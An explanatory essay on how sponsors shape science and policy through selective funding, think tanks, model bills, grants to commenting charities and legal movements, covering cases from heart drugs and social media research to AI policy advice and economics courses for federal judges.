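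The borrowed text is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The foundation's panel consisted mostly of the institute's own advisers, so part of the report may have repeated ideas they had already brought to the institute. The institute had already investigated the enzyme and the vaccine. In September 1969, before the foundation submitted anything, the institute's scientific director told an industry symposium that eliminating sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". The historians relied on one archive, could not interview the people involved, and say it is unclear why the institute took that view. The foundation worked to keep the government's priorities close to its own, but the institute might have chosen the same priorities anyway.

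### Honest cardiologists and a harmful drug

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that a sponsor can bias a whole field without changing any scientist's mind. Their historical case is the testing of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats set off most heart attacks, but in the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test whether the drugs helped. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

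Drug companies approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he took industry money. He published prolifically, and manufacturers arranged for him to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. His measure for evaluating them gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded cardiologists helped lead that trial, which supports Holman and Bruner's view that these researchers were honest. But the companies did more than choose whom to fund, since their conference presented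 only one side.

To isolate the effect of selection, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose whether to give patients a drug. Patients recover 45 percent of the time with the drug and 50 percent of the time without it. In each round, the researchers try whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and their contacts' results, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Researchers also differ in how they measure recovery, so some methods make the drug look better than it is.

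The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. From time to time, a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying researcher *k* is *E<sub>k</sub>* / Σ*E<sub>n</sub>*, where *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs in a round and the sum covers everyone the newcomer could copy. Company money therefore produces more favourable data now and makes later newcomers more likely to copy the methods it funds.

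In Holman and Bruner's simulation, even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the money made no difference because the company had no one to favor. Holman and Bruner showed that, under these assumptions, a company can mislead a field just by choosing whom to fund, but a simulation cannot measure how often this happens in practice.

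In Holman and Bruner's model, public funding made matters worse when the funder rewarded output. A public agency supported every researcher above a productivity threshold, and company money helped its recipients pass that threshold, so they received public money as well. The researchers as a group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging who qualified.

### A worked example with 100 laboratories

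Suppose a product is harmful and each of 100 laboratories publishes one study of it a year. Fifty laboratories follow users over a long period and detect the harm 80 percent of the time. The other fifty use a short test that detects it 30 percent of the time. All report their findings truthfully. Each year, 40 of the long studies and 15 of the short ones find harm, so 55 percent of the literature reports harm.

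The manufacturer now doubles the output of the laboratories that use the short test. They publish 100 studies, 30 of which report harm. The long studies add 40 more findings of harm, so 70 of the 150 studies, or 47 percent, report it. The number of studies that found no harm has risen from 45 to 80, and most of the literature favours the manufacturer.

If new laboratories copy old ones in proportion to their output, as in Holman and Bruner's model, the shift continues for as long as the manufacturer keeps paying:

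| | Laboratories using long studies | Laboratories using the short test | Studies a year | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 50 | 50 | 100 | 55% |
| Sponsor doubles output of short tests | 50 | 50 | 150 | 47% |
| After every laboratory has been replaced once | 33 | 67 | 167 | 40% |
| After every laboratory has been replaced twice | 20 | 80 | 180 | 36% |

The sponsored laboratories report harm 30 percent of the time and the others 80 percent, so a critic who compared the two groups would find a large funding effect, but would be wrong to accuse anyone of dishonesty. Simply counting papers would mislead a reader, but sorting them by method would show that neither method's results had changed.

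A funder who fears the product can shift the literature in the same way. If a foundation doubled the output of the long studies instead, the share reporting harm would rise to 95 out of 150, or 63 percent. Here that would bring the literature closer to the truth, but if the product were safe and the long studies prone to false alarms, the same grant would mislead people.

### Who studies social media

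Social media research is a useful test because the companies that own the platforms fund scientists and hold the data they need. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. The journals' disclosure rules cover the three to five years before publication, so the researchers counted ties from that period.

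By this measure, 49 percent of the articles had ties that the authors should have disclosed. Readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent of cases. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

Only 21 percent of the authors had ties to the companies. The researchers added up each author's years of funding from, or collaboration with, each company, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. If those years had been spread equally among all the authors with ties, the top tenth would have had only about half. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie.

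Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news coverage, policy documents and social media posts. Editors with ties handled 35 percent of the articles for which Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify an academic editor. Of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals published, about 30 percent had ties. Extending that rate to anonymous reviewers, the team estimates that about four in five articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with ties. This is their least certain figure, because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

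The team also grouped the articles into five topics by shared references. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's own design. They were about average in research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. The pattern is consistent with what the group called industrial distraction in its 2025 paper, in which a company funds sound research into other causes of a problem, as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee did.

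Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose people who already had suitable ones. Nor can they tell whether prominence leads to ties or results from them. They studied only leading journals. They compared broad topics rather than conclusions, so they did not measure a funding effect. Public records also miss consulting, gifts and shareholdings. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public data showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company funded them. The true share of articles with ties is therefore probably above 49 percent.

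The most common tie in that figure was collaboration, which need not have involved money, so the figure does not mean that companies paid for half the research. A grant from Google counted as a tie even if the article concerned another company's platform. Two of the four authors disclose small ties themselves, including conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for. The team has not released its data because that would identify individuals, so particular cases are harder for others to check.

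### AI researchers and the companies they study

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is an early comparison of technology companies' funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of science. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the CVs and websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received money from a large technology company. Of the 33 in this group who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58 percent) had received such money.

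The figure in their data for AI researchers in general is also 58 percent (48 of 83), so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. The samples are small, and the pair could not classify another 118 professors. They do not accuse the companies of trying to distort the field, which they say they could not prove without internal documents like those that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. They admit they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes. That reaction may get people to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it is not evidence. Google has made a similar argument itself, questioning a watchdog group's research because the group took money from Oracle, a Google rival.

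*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) provides more recent figures from a much larger sample, about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year in the data. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent. Among the industry-funded papers, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

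These numbers understate the companies' role. Gnewuch and Ruas counted only funding that a paper acknowledged, and a company's own staff may have no grant to acknowledge. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences. Neither they nor Abdalla and Abdalla compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers, so neither study shows a funding effect in AI research.

AI companies may influence research more through control of their systems than through grants. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a curated list of 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them and universities produced one, with the rest coming from partnerships and other organisations. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which Stanford HAI warns makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit development and check safety claims. Doll and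 Hill could compare smokers with non-smokers without asking a cigarette company, but someone studying how training made a leading AI model behave dangerously may need the developer's help.

The help that social media companies give researchers can vary greatly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for data, then learned after writing several papers that it left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no independent way to check the data.

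### Access or bias?

Companies and their academic partners can reply that some research is impossible without industry access. Only a platform's owner can run an experiment across the whole platform, and only a developer can let outsiders examine an unreleased model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this and do not want to ban collaboration. The extra attention that papers with industry ties receive may partly reflect better data.

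If access to inside data fully explained the ties, however, they should be most common where such data matter most. Research on how a platform's design affects its users badly needs inside data, yet in the 2026 study ties were rare in the topic closest to this research. This is only modest evidence of bias, because many of the papers on that topic were about the structure of networks, which researchers can partly study with public data.

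A better test would give different researchers the same access. A company or regulator could approve a pool of qualified applicants and choose by lottery who gets to use a dataset or model. An investigator could then compare the winners' findings with those of researchers the company had chosen. If the company's researchers found less harm in the same data, access could not explain the difference. To find out whether money had changed researchers' views, the investigator could compare their methods before and after they received it, as Holman and Bruner did with Morganroth.

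Even a fair lottery would not help if the company withheld the data that mattered. Four laboratories are studying teenagers on Meta's platforms in a project with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. They are not allowed to request the specific posts that the teenagers saw. Meta's researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for others. Without the posts, the outside laboratories could miss harm from such content even if their work were flawless.

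An investigator should also check whether a company applies the same statistical standard to good and bad news. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold in a study that reported benefits for users' well-being. A later project by Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter one. Votes for Donald Trump dropped 2.6 percent among people who left the platform, which would have been significant under the lenient threshold but was not under the stricter one. The problem is the inconsistency, since the stricter standard is good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once.

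For AI, these comparisons would require records of which researchers a developer denied access to its models and which studies it began but never published. They would also require a group of researchers who had access but no ties to the developer. Abdalla and Abdalla thought legislation could create such a group by forcing companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems.

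## Think tanks and ready-made policy

Few legislators read scientific journals, so a sponsor who has shaped a field's research still needs someone to turn the findings into briefings, testimony and draft laws. Think tanks, which research and promote policies, do much of this work. They give officials information subsidies, meaning free research, drafting or expertise that makes one side's case easier to adopt. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy popularised the term in 1982. Journalists receive these subsidies too. The sponsor doesn't have to bribe the recipients or even change their minds.

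### Why lobbyists spend their time on friends

Decades of research had found that lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them, even though undecided legislators would be better targets if the goal were to change votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) set out to explain why. They doubted that lobbyists were buying votes, partly because one careful study had found that farm groups swung votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra campaign contributions, which almost anyone could afford. Congressional offices also seek advice from think tanks such as the libertarian Cato Institute, which have no campaign money to offer.

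Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but lack the time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply analysis, material for speeches and estimates of how colleagues will vote. With that help, friendly legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

In their model, a legislator divides limited effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Lobbying increases the effort available without changing the legislator's preferences. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and always spends 20 percent of its time on the lobbyist's issue. If the lobbyist does 20 hours of the office's work, the office in effect has 120 hours and spends 24 of them on the issue, so the lobbyist's 20 hours of work add only four hours to the issue. The same help would add 12 hours in an office that spends 60 percent of its time on the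 issue, so lobbyists gain the most by helping their strongest allies.

A lobbyist gains more by offering help that the office can use only if it also does some of the work, such as developing an amendment together. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office puts in, the first office's 20 hours become 40, and the lobbyist has again contributed 20. The offer may also tempt the legislator to take staff off other issues, though a legislator who opposes the lobbyist's goal would have no use for it.

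Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to persuade a legislator only when the legislator has weak views, the matter will come to a public vote and the result is in doubt. Their paper offers a theory and some predictions but does not test them, and other researchers have found that lobbyists lobby undecided legislators as well as allies. Still, the theory explains how money can affect policy without corrupting anyone. A legislator who says that lobbyists just provide information may be telling the truth, but the groups that can afford to provide it still get more of the legislator's effort.

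### The Powell memorandum and the Heritage Foundation

In August 1971 Lewis Powell, a corporate lawyer and a director of Philip Morris, wrote a confidential memorandum for the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business association. Powell thought critics in universities, the media and politics were attacking the free enterprise system and that business had barely responded. He wanted the Chamber to hire scholars and speakers, review textbooks, monitor television and go to court. He also called for long-range planning, joint financing and consistent action over many years, which together nearly define an influence campaign. Two months later President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson revealed the memo in 1972.

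Many later writers have treated the memo as the blueprint for the conservative institutions of the following decades. The best evidence for this is that Joseph Coors, a brewer, reportedly found the memo stirring and soon afterwards put up $250,000 to start what became the Heritage Foundation. But the American Enterprise Institute, a business-friendly think tank, was already more than thirty years old. Congress and Nixon had also just created several new regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency, so companies had reason to organise without Powell's advice. The journalist Mark Schmitt argued in 2005 that the memo's importance was largely a legend. The historian Kim Phillips-Fein gives it more weight, as a document that gave clear form to worries businesspeople already had. Her view fits the evidence better than the blueprint story does, because the memo shows only what one well-connected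 lawyer proposed, and donors and organisers had their own motives and plans.

Two congressional aides, Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, founded the Heritage Foundation in 1973. They said the American Enterprise Institute had frustrated them by delivering a useful study of supersonic airliners only after Congress had voted, to avoid seeming to influence the result. Heritage specialised in short papers that reached legislators before a vote. For the incoming Reagan administration it produced *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of about 1,100 pages and 2,000 recommendations. Heritage later said that the administration had carried out or begun about 60 percent of them within a year. That figure doesn't measure Heritage's influence, since Reagan had campaigned on similar ideas and would have pursued many of them anyway. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict a smaller but real effect, in which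 an administration that already agreed with Heritage, and had a government to staff, got more done because Heritage had already written the plans.

Think tanks also gave dissenting ideas an outlet. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* cites an analysis which found that 130 of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005 had links to conservative think tanks.

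### Model bills

Weyrich also helped to found the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) in 1973. Its members are state legislators, who pay small dues, and companies and other private groups, which provide most of the money. They meet to draft and approve model bills, which legislators can adapt and introduce in their own states. Many state legislators work part-time and have little or no staff, so a finished bill with supporting arguments is very useful to them.

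In *State Capture* (2019), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez measured how often legislators used these drafts by comparing the text of ALEC's model bills with state legislation. He used methods like those that detect plagiarism, because long shared passages are unlikely to be a coincidence. He found that legislators copied more when they had less time and staff, and when they were conservative or close to business. Both results fit the idea of a subsidy, since these legislators needed help and already agreed with the source.

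Text comparison misses laws that express ALEC's ideas in new words. It can also mislead when ALEC based its model on an existing state law. Even when it shows where a legislator got the wording, it doesn't show whether the state would have passed a similar law anyway.

In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. The sources of the model legislation included companies, unions and advocacy groups on the left and right.

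Model bills now cover AI. ALEC offers a model "right to compute" act, and Montana enacted a law of the same name in 2025. The Montana law allows the state to restrict lawful uses of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A law of this kind makes every later restriction harder to justify.

### The billion dollars that was not spent on climate denial

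To estimate how much money supports organisations that oppose action on climate change, the sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 such groups in the United States and used tax records to add up their income from 2003 to 2010. His 2014 paper put their combined income at just over $900 million a year. The *Guardian* reported this as conservative groups spending up to $1 billion a year to fight climate action, and Drexel News, from Brulle's own university, repeated the headline in *Conservative groups spend up to $1bn a year to fight action* (2013).

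The Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation, correctly objected that Brulle had measured income rather than spending, and had not separated climate work from the groups' other work. Heritage, for example, also works on taxes, welfare and defence. Brulle had told the *Guardian* much the same thing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Meet the Money Behind the Climate Denial Movement* quotes him as saying that "not all of this income was devoted to climate change activities".

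In *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle, Hall and colleagues later estimated how much 128 organisations spent on climate work from 2003 to 2018. They collected more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites and used software to sort them by topic. If a tenth of an organisation's documents in a given year were mainly about climate or energy, the researchers assumed that a tenth of its spending was too. Their estimate averaged $36 million a year, out of total contributions of $616 million. That is about 6 percent, though the paper's text puts the share at 8 percent. The estimate peaked at $57 million in 2012.

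The assumption is crude, because a lawsuit costs more than a blog post. The $36 million also covers only charities and social-welfare organisations. It leaves out trade associations and the fossil-fuel companies' own lobbying and advertising, so it isn't the full cost of opposing climate policy.

The sources of the money are even less certain than its use. Brulle and colleagues could not identify who gave 74 percent of the contributions. Among the grants they could trace, 1 percent of the funders supplied 67 percent of the money. The three largest recipients were the American Enterprise Institute, Heritage and the Hoover Institution, as in the 2014 study. Brulle and colleagues attribute this stability to a conservative strategy of supporting institutions for decades, and contrast it with progressive foundations that pay for short projects. Their data show steady conservative funding but include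 no comparable set of progressive organisations, so the contrast depends on older research.

### Corporate money and the language of climate texts

Knowing who funded an organisation doesn't show whether the money changed what it wrote. The Yale sociologist Justin Farrell looked for a connection in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016). He collected 40,785 texts on climate change, including press releases, policy statements and blog articles, written between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organisations sceptical of climate action. Common Dreams (2015) put the total at some 39 million words. Farrell counted an organisation as corporate-backed if it had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, which draw on an oil and chemicals fortune. He then used a computer to group the texts by theme and compared organisations with and without that backing.

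Some themes became more prominent among the organisations with corporate money, including the claims that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide has benefits (World Economic Forum, 2015).

Farrell concluded that corporate funding influenced the content of the texts. A weaker conclusion is safer, because ExxonMobil may have chosen organisations that were already inclined to write this way. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, a later study by other researchers, describes his result as a correlation. Its own comparison of funding and specific claims had only 14 observations, too few to settle whether the funding or the claims came first.

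### Charities that comment after a grant

US federal agencies are a better place to study this question because they must usually publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Researchers can therefore see who commented, when, and what they said. An official may discount a company's objection but take notice when an apparently unconnected charity agrees.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) combined comments submitted on rules between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from foundations linked to large US companies. The sample included 892 companies and 11,002 non-profits that had ever received a grant from one of these foundations and had commented on at least one rule. Because some companies and non-profits naturally share interests, the study compared each company and non-profit pair with the same pair in other years.

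In the year after a grant, a non-profit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. The increase is from a low base, since any given company and non-profit seldom comment on the same rule. Still, about 10 percent of the average company's comments were on rules that one of its recent grantees had also commented on. The donor's and non-profit's comments were also most similar just after a grant, and the researchers checked that similarly worded comments did not take opposite positions.

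Agencies publish a discussion of the comments with each final rule. Bertrand and colleagues found that the language of this discussion was closer to a company's comment when a recent grantee of the company had also commented. This suggests that the company received more attention, but not necessarily a more favorable rule. Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain to a court why they rejected it.

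Bertrand and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the pattern. One is that charities change their comments in return for money. The researchers cite the Coca-Cola Foundation's $1 million gift to the professional association of US children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay but called the evidence "unclear" after the gift. The other is that companies give money to charities that already share their view of a coming rule, so that the charities can afford to comment. The data do not rule this out, but the close timing makes it less plausible as a full explanation, because a company would have to spot each moment of agreement and give money just before it.

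Grants of this kind may be a substantial part of corporate political activity. An earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of large companies' charitable giving was politically motivated, which would be two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave to candidates each year.

### A think tank that already agreed

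A think tank that has opposed regulation of new technologies for twenty years might publish four papers a year on AI. If an AI company then gives it enough money to publish twelve, and its staff write exactly what they believe, the company has not bought their opinion.

Industry can influence policy advice through industrial selection, which means funding people who already hold favourable views. A grant to a think tank that already opposes regulation works as an information subsidy. If the grant lets it publish twelve papers a year instead of four, while a think tank on the other side still publishes four, a legislator's aide who used to find equal numbers now finds three papers against regulation for every one in favour. The think tank can also give friendly legislators more help with amendments and speeches.

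Disclosing who funded a comment matters even when the view is sincere. Bertrand and colleagues point out that an official learns something from a group's decision to comment at all. If a charity with a small budget spends its own money to object to a rule, the official can infer that it cares a great deal. That inference is mistaken if a company paid for the work.

The clearest sign that a grant did more than increase a think tank's output would be a reversal, after the grant, on a question that affects the donor. It is easier to miss a think tank going silent on such a question. One that had criticised both government and corporate surveillance could stop writing about corporate surveillance without publishing anything insincere.

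### Who pays for AI policy advice

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, has one of the largest disclosed financial ties to a technology fortune. The *New Statesman* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported in September 2025 that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, had given or pledged at least £257 million to it since 2021. In April 2025 the institute recommended that Britain let developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. This policy would help the AI developers that Oracle supplies with data centres.

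The institute was publishing on technology policy in 2018, before Ellison's foundation began funding it, and it says it is independent of its donors. His money may therefore have expanded a programme whose outlook he liked. A subsidy on that scale can matter a great deal to governments short of technical staff, and the institute also advises such governments directly.

Most other links are only partly public. The Brookings Institution notes on relevant articles that companies such as Google and Meta are among its donors. Google has published a list of the think tanks and advocacy groups that receive the most money from its US policy staff, but not the amounts. US charities must report their large donors to the tax authorities, but most can keep the names from the public. Bertrand and colleagues could trace grants from corporate foundations but not direct gifts from companies. Nobody can therefore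 add up the AI industry's spending on think tanks from public records, and a published total would deserve the same suspicion as the billion-dollar figure for climate denial. Funders concerned about AI safety also pay for think-tank research and fellowships, and the same questions apply to them.

### What commenters tell AI regulators

Public comments are one place to check whether AI companies are overwhelming officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. They left out comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They used language models to extract each source that a commenter cited, and checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand.

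Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. The table compares comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Number of sources cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
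| Individuals | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations. Businesses mostly cited websites, which can include anything from technical reports to company blogs.

Commenters of all types cited their own work. Of these self-citations, 55 percent came from 38 organisations, among which civil society groups were the largest group. Businesses did not cite themselves reliably more often than other commenters. When they cited their own research, 64 percent of the papers had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

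Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear that industry captures regulators through an information advantage. They also think the companies' sparse citations conflict with their calls for evidence-based policy. A citation count is limited evidence for either conclusion. A developer can describe how its own system works, or what a rule would cost to follow, without citing anyone, and that may be the information an agency most needs and can least easily check. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, but the citation count includes only data that came with a reference.

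Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the evidence affected any decision, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. The comments are also the most public part of the process. A company can help a friendly official draft a rule in a meeting instead. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to report the topic and the agency, but not what they said or handed over.

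## Changing the law through the courts

Companies that fail to stop a rule can still ask a court to strike it down. A company fighting one rule or one claim mostly wants to win that case. Cigarette makers fought smokers' claims this way for decades. A campaign to change legal doctrine is more ambitious, because a doctrine is a principle that judges apply to every later case of the same kind, including those about rules not yet written.

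Suppose a labelling rule costs an industry $1 million a year in each state that adopts it. One state has adopted it, and 30 others will copy it unless a court strikes it down. A lawsuit has a 25 percent chance of success. Its expected saving is $250,000 a year if a win affects only the first state, but $7.75 million a year if a win also stops the other 30. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organisations which are often in court can plan for these wider effects. They settle cases that might produce a bad precedent and pursue those that might produce a good one.

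Changing a legal doctrine takes sympathetic plaintiffs, scholars who make the argument respectable, lawyers trained to argue it and judges willing to listen. The best-known American example is the campaign by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against school segregation. From the 1930s its lawyers challenged segregation in graduate and law schools, where unequal treatment was easiest to prove, and built on their victories there to win *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

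### How conservatives built a legal movement

Liberal lawyers already had a strong network when conservatives began to organise, as the political scientist Steven Teles explains in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). A review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books gives some details. The number of full-time law professors grew by nearly 250 percent between 1962 and 1977, just as law students were moving to the left. The Ford Foundation helped to build a network of liberal public interest law firms and paid for law school programmes whose students worked for such firms. For a long time, Republican presidents' judicial appointments did little to reverse the trend.

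In the 1970s businesspeople responded by founding regional law firms of their own, such as the Pacific Legal Foundation and the Mountain States Legal Foundation. These firms worked on many subjects and mostly filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders to a case, on matters that interested their business patrons. Like Lewis Powell in his 1971 memorandum, they assumed that judges would become more restrained once they heard the other side. Teles (2009) calls that approach a failure in *Response*, a reply to critics of his book. One difficulty was that many companies profit from government favours. When Mountain States challenged a government-created monopoly, its most important funder, the brewer Joseph Coors, left its board.

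Michael Horowitz, soon to be a lawyer in the Reagan administration, argued in a memo that circulated among conservative foundations that the regional firms looked like mouthpieces for business. He said conservatives should keep their distance from business leaders, recruit idealistic young lawyers and represent underdogs whom large institutions had treated unfairly.

Two disillusioned veterans of the regional firms put this into practice when they founded the Institute for Justice in 1991. It represented African-American hairdressers and taxi drivers who challenged licensing rules that kept them out of work. In 2005 it lost *Kelo v. City of New London*, in which the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for private development. The decision was so unpopular that most states later restricted such takings. The Center for Individual Rights, another newer firm, also kept away from business.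 Both firms asked judges to extend constitutional rights, whereas the regional firms had asked judges to do less.

Law students founded the Federalist Society in 1982 to hold debates and bring conservative lawyers together. It takes no positions on policy and does not endorse judicial candidates, which has helped it avoid splits between libertarians and social conservatives. Membership helped the Reagan administration identify people who shared its views. According to *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, another review of the book, Teles's most important finding is that public demand for legal change does not by itself supply the advocates, firms and judges who can bring it about.

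Conservative foundations were patient with these organisations. Teles describes their method as "spread betting", in which they backed many people with different ideas and then gave more to those who did well. They gave general support, without the elaborate evaluations that liberal foundations tended to demand. He also rejects the belief that conservatives won because they had more money. He found that only one of the 100 largest US foundations, the Bradley Foundation at number 83, actively supported conservative policy, media and academic organisations.

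That comparison leaves out individual donors, as Teles partly acknowledges, and it dates from 2009. In 2021 the manufacturer Barre Seid gave $1.6 billion to a trust run by Leonard Leo, a long-time leader of the Federalist Society. Teles's history is a good guide to how the conservative legal movement developed, but archival evidence cannot show how far the law would have shifted without the movement. He also warns against the "myth of diabolical competence", the belief that conservatives had a detailed plan from the start.

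### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Researchers had data to measure the effect of one part of the movement, a two-week economics course for federal judges that the law professor Henry Manne began in 1976. His Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami, paid for a hotel by the beach and invited the judges' families. Business foundations and corporations provided much of the money. Manne recalled that he wrote to eleven large companies asking for $10,000 each, with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law, and that all eleven gave the money.

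*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) examined what the judges did after taking the course. Almost half of federal judges took it between 1976 and 1999. Manne invited all of them and admitted them in the order they applied, partly to avoid suspicion that he was recruiting judges whom donors wanted. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could hold, so some had to wait for a later session, and the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck.

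Comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. Ash and colleagues therefore compared each judge before and after the course, and measured the change against colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. In simplified form, their equation is:

*Y* = *α<sub>j</sub>* + *α<sub>ct</sub>* + *γZ<sub>jt</sub>* + *ε*

*Y* is the outcome of a case, such as a vote against an agency. *α<sub>j</sub>* is judge *j*'s usual tendency, and *α<sub>ct</sub>* is anything that affected all of court *c* in year *t*. *Z<sub>jt</sub>* is 1 once the judge has attended the course and 0 before, *γ* is the effect of the course, and *ε* is what the other terms don't explain. If a judge's votes against agencies rise from 40 to 60 percent after the course, while those of comparable colleagues rise from 40 to 45 percent, the estimated effect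 is 15 percentage points. Courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so the change is unlikely to come from a different mix of cases.

The data covered about 200,000 published decisions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. The October 2024 manuscript by Ash and colleagues gives these estimates:

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
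|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting already |
| Antitrust decisions | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |
| Offenders sent to prison | Up 6 percentage points | Reliable only for the first two years |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20 percent | Depends more on the statistical method |

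The agency cases concerned bodies such as the National Labor Relations Board and the Environmental Protection Agency, which early writers on law and economics had often criticised. The sentencing result is harder to explain. Economists had argued that harsher penalties deter crime, but an economist could equally point to the cost of prisons. Prison became 8 percentage points more likely for non-drug crimes. The 4-point rise for drug crimes was not statistically significant, and Milton Friedman, one of the teachers, wanted drugs legalised.

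The antitrust result weakened as the research progressed. In the abstract of an earlier version, Ash and colleagues (2022) said that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but the published abstract omits this. The companies that answered Manne's appeal had heard mostly about antitrust, the area where the evidence of an effect is weakest. However, with about 100 cases, the researchers could have missed a substantial change.

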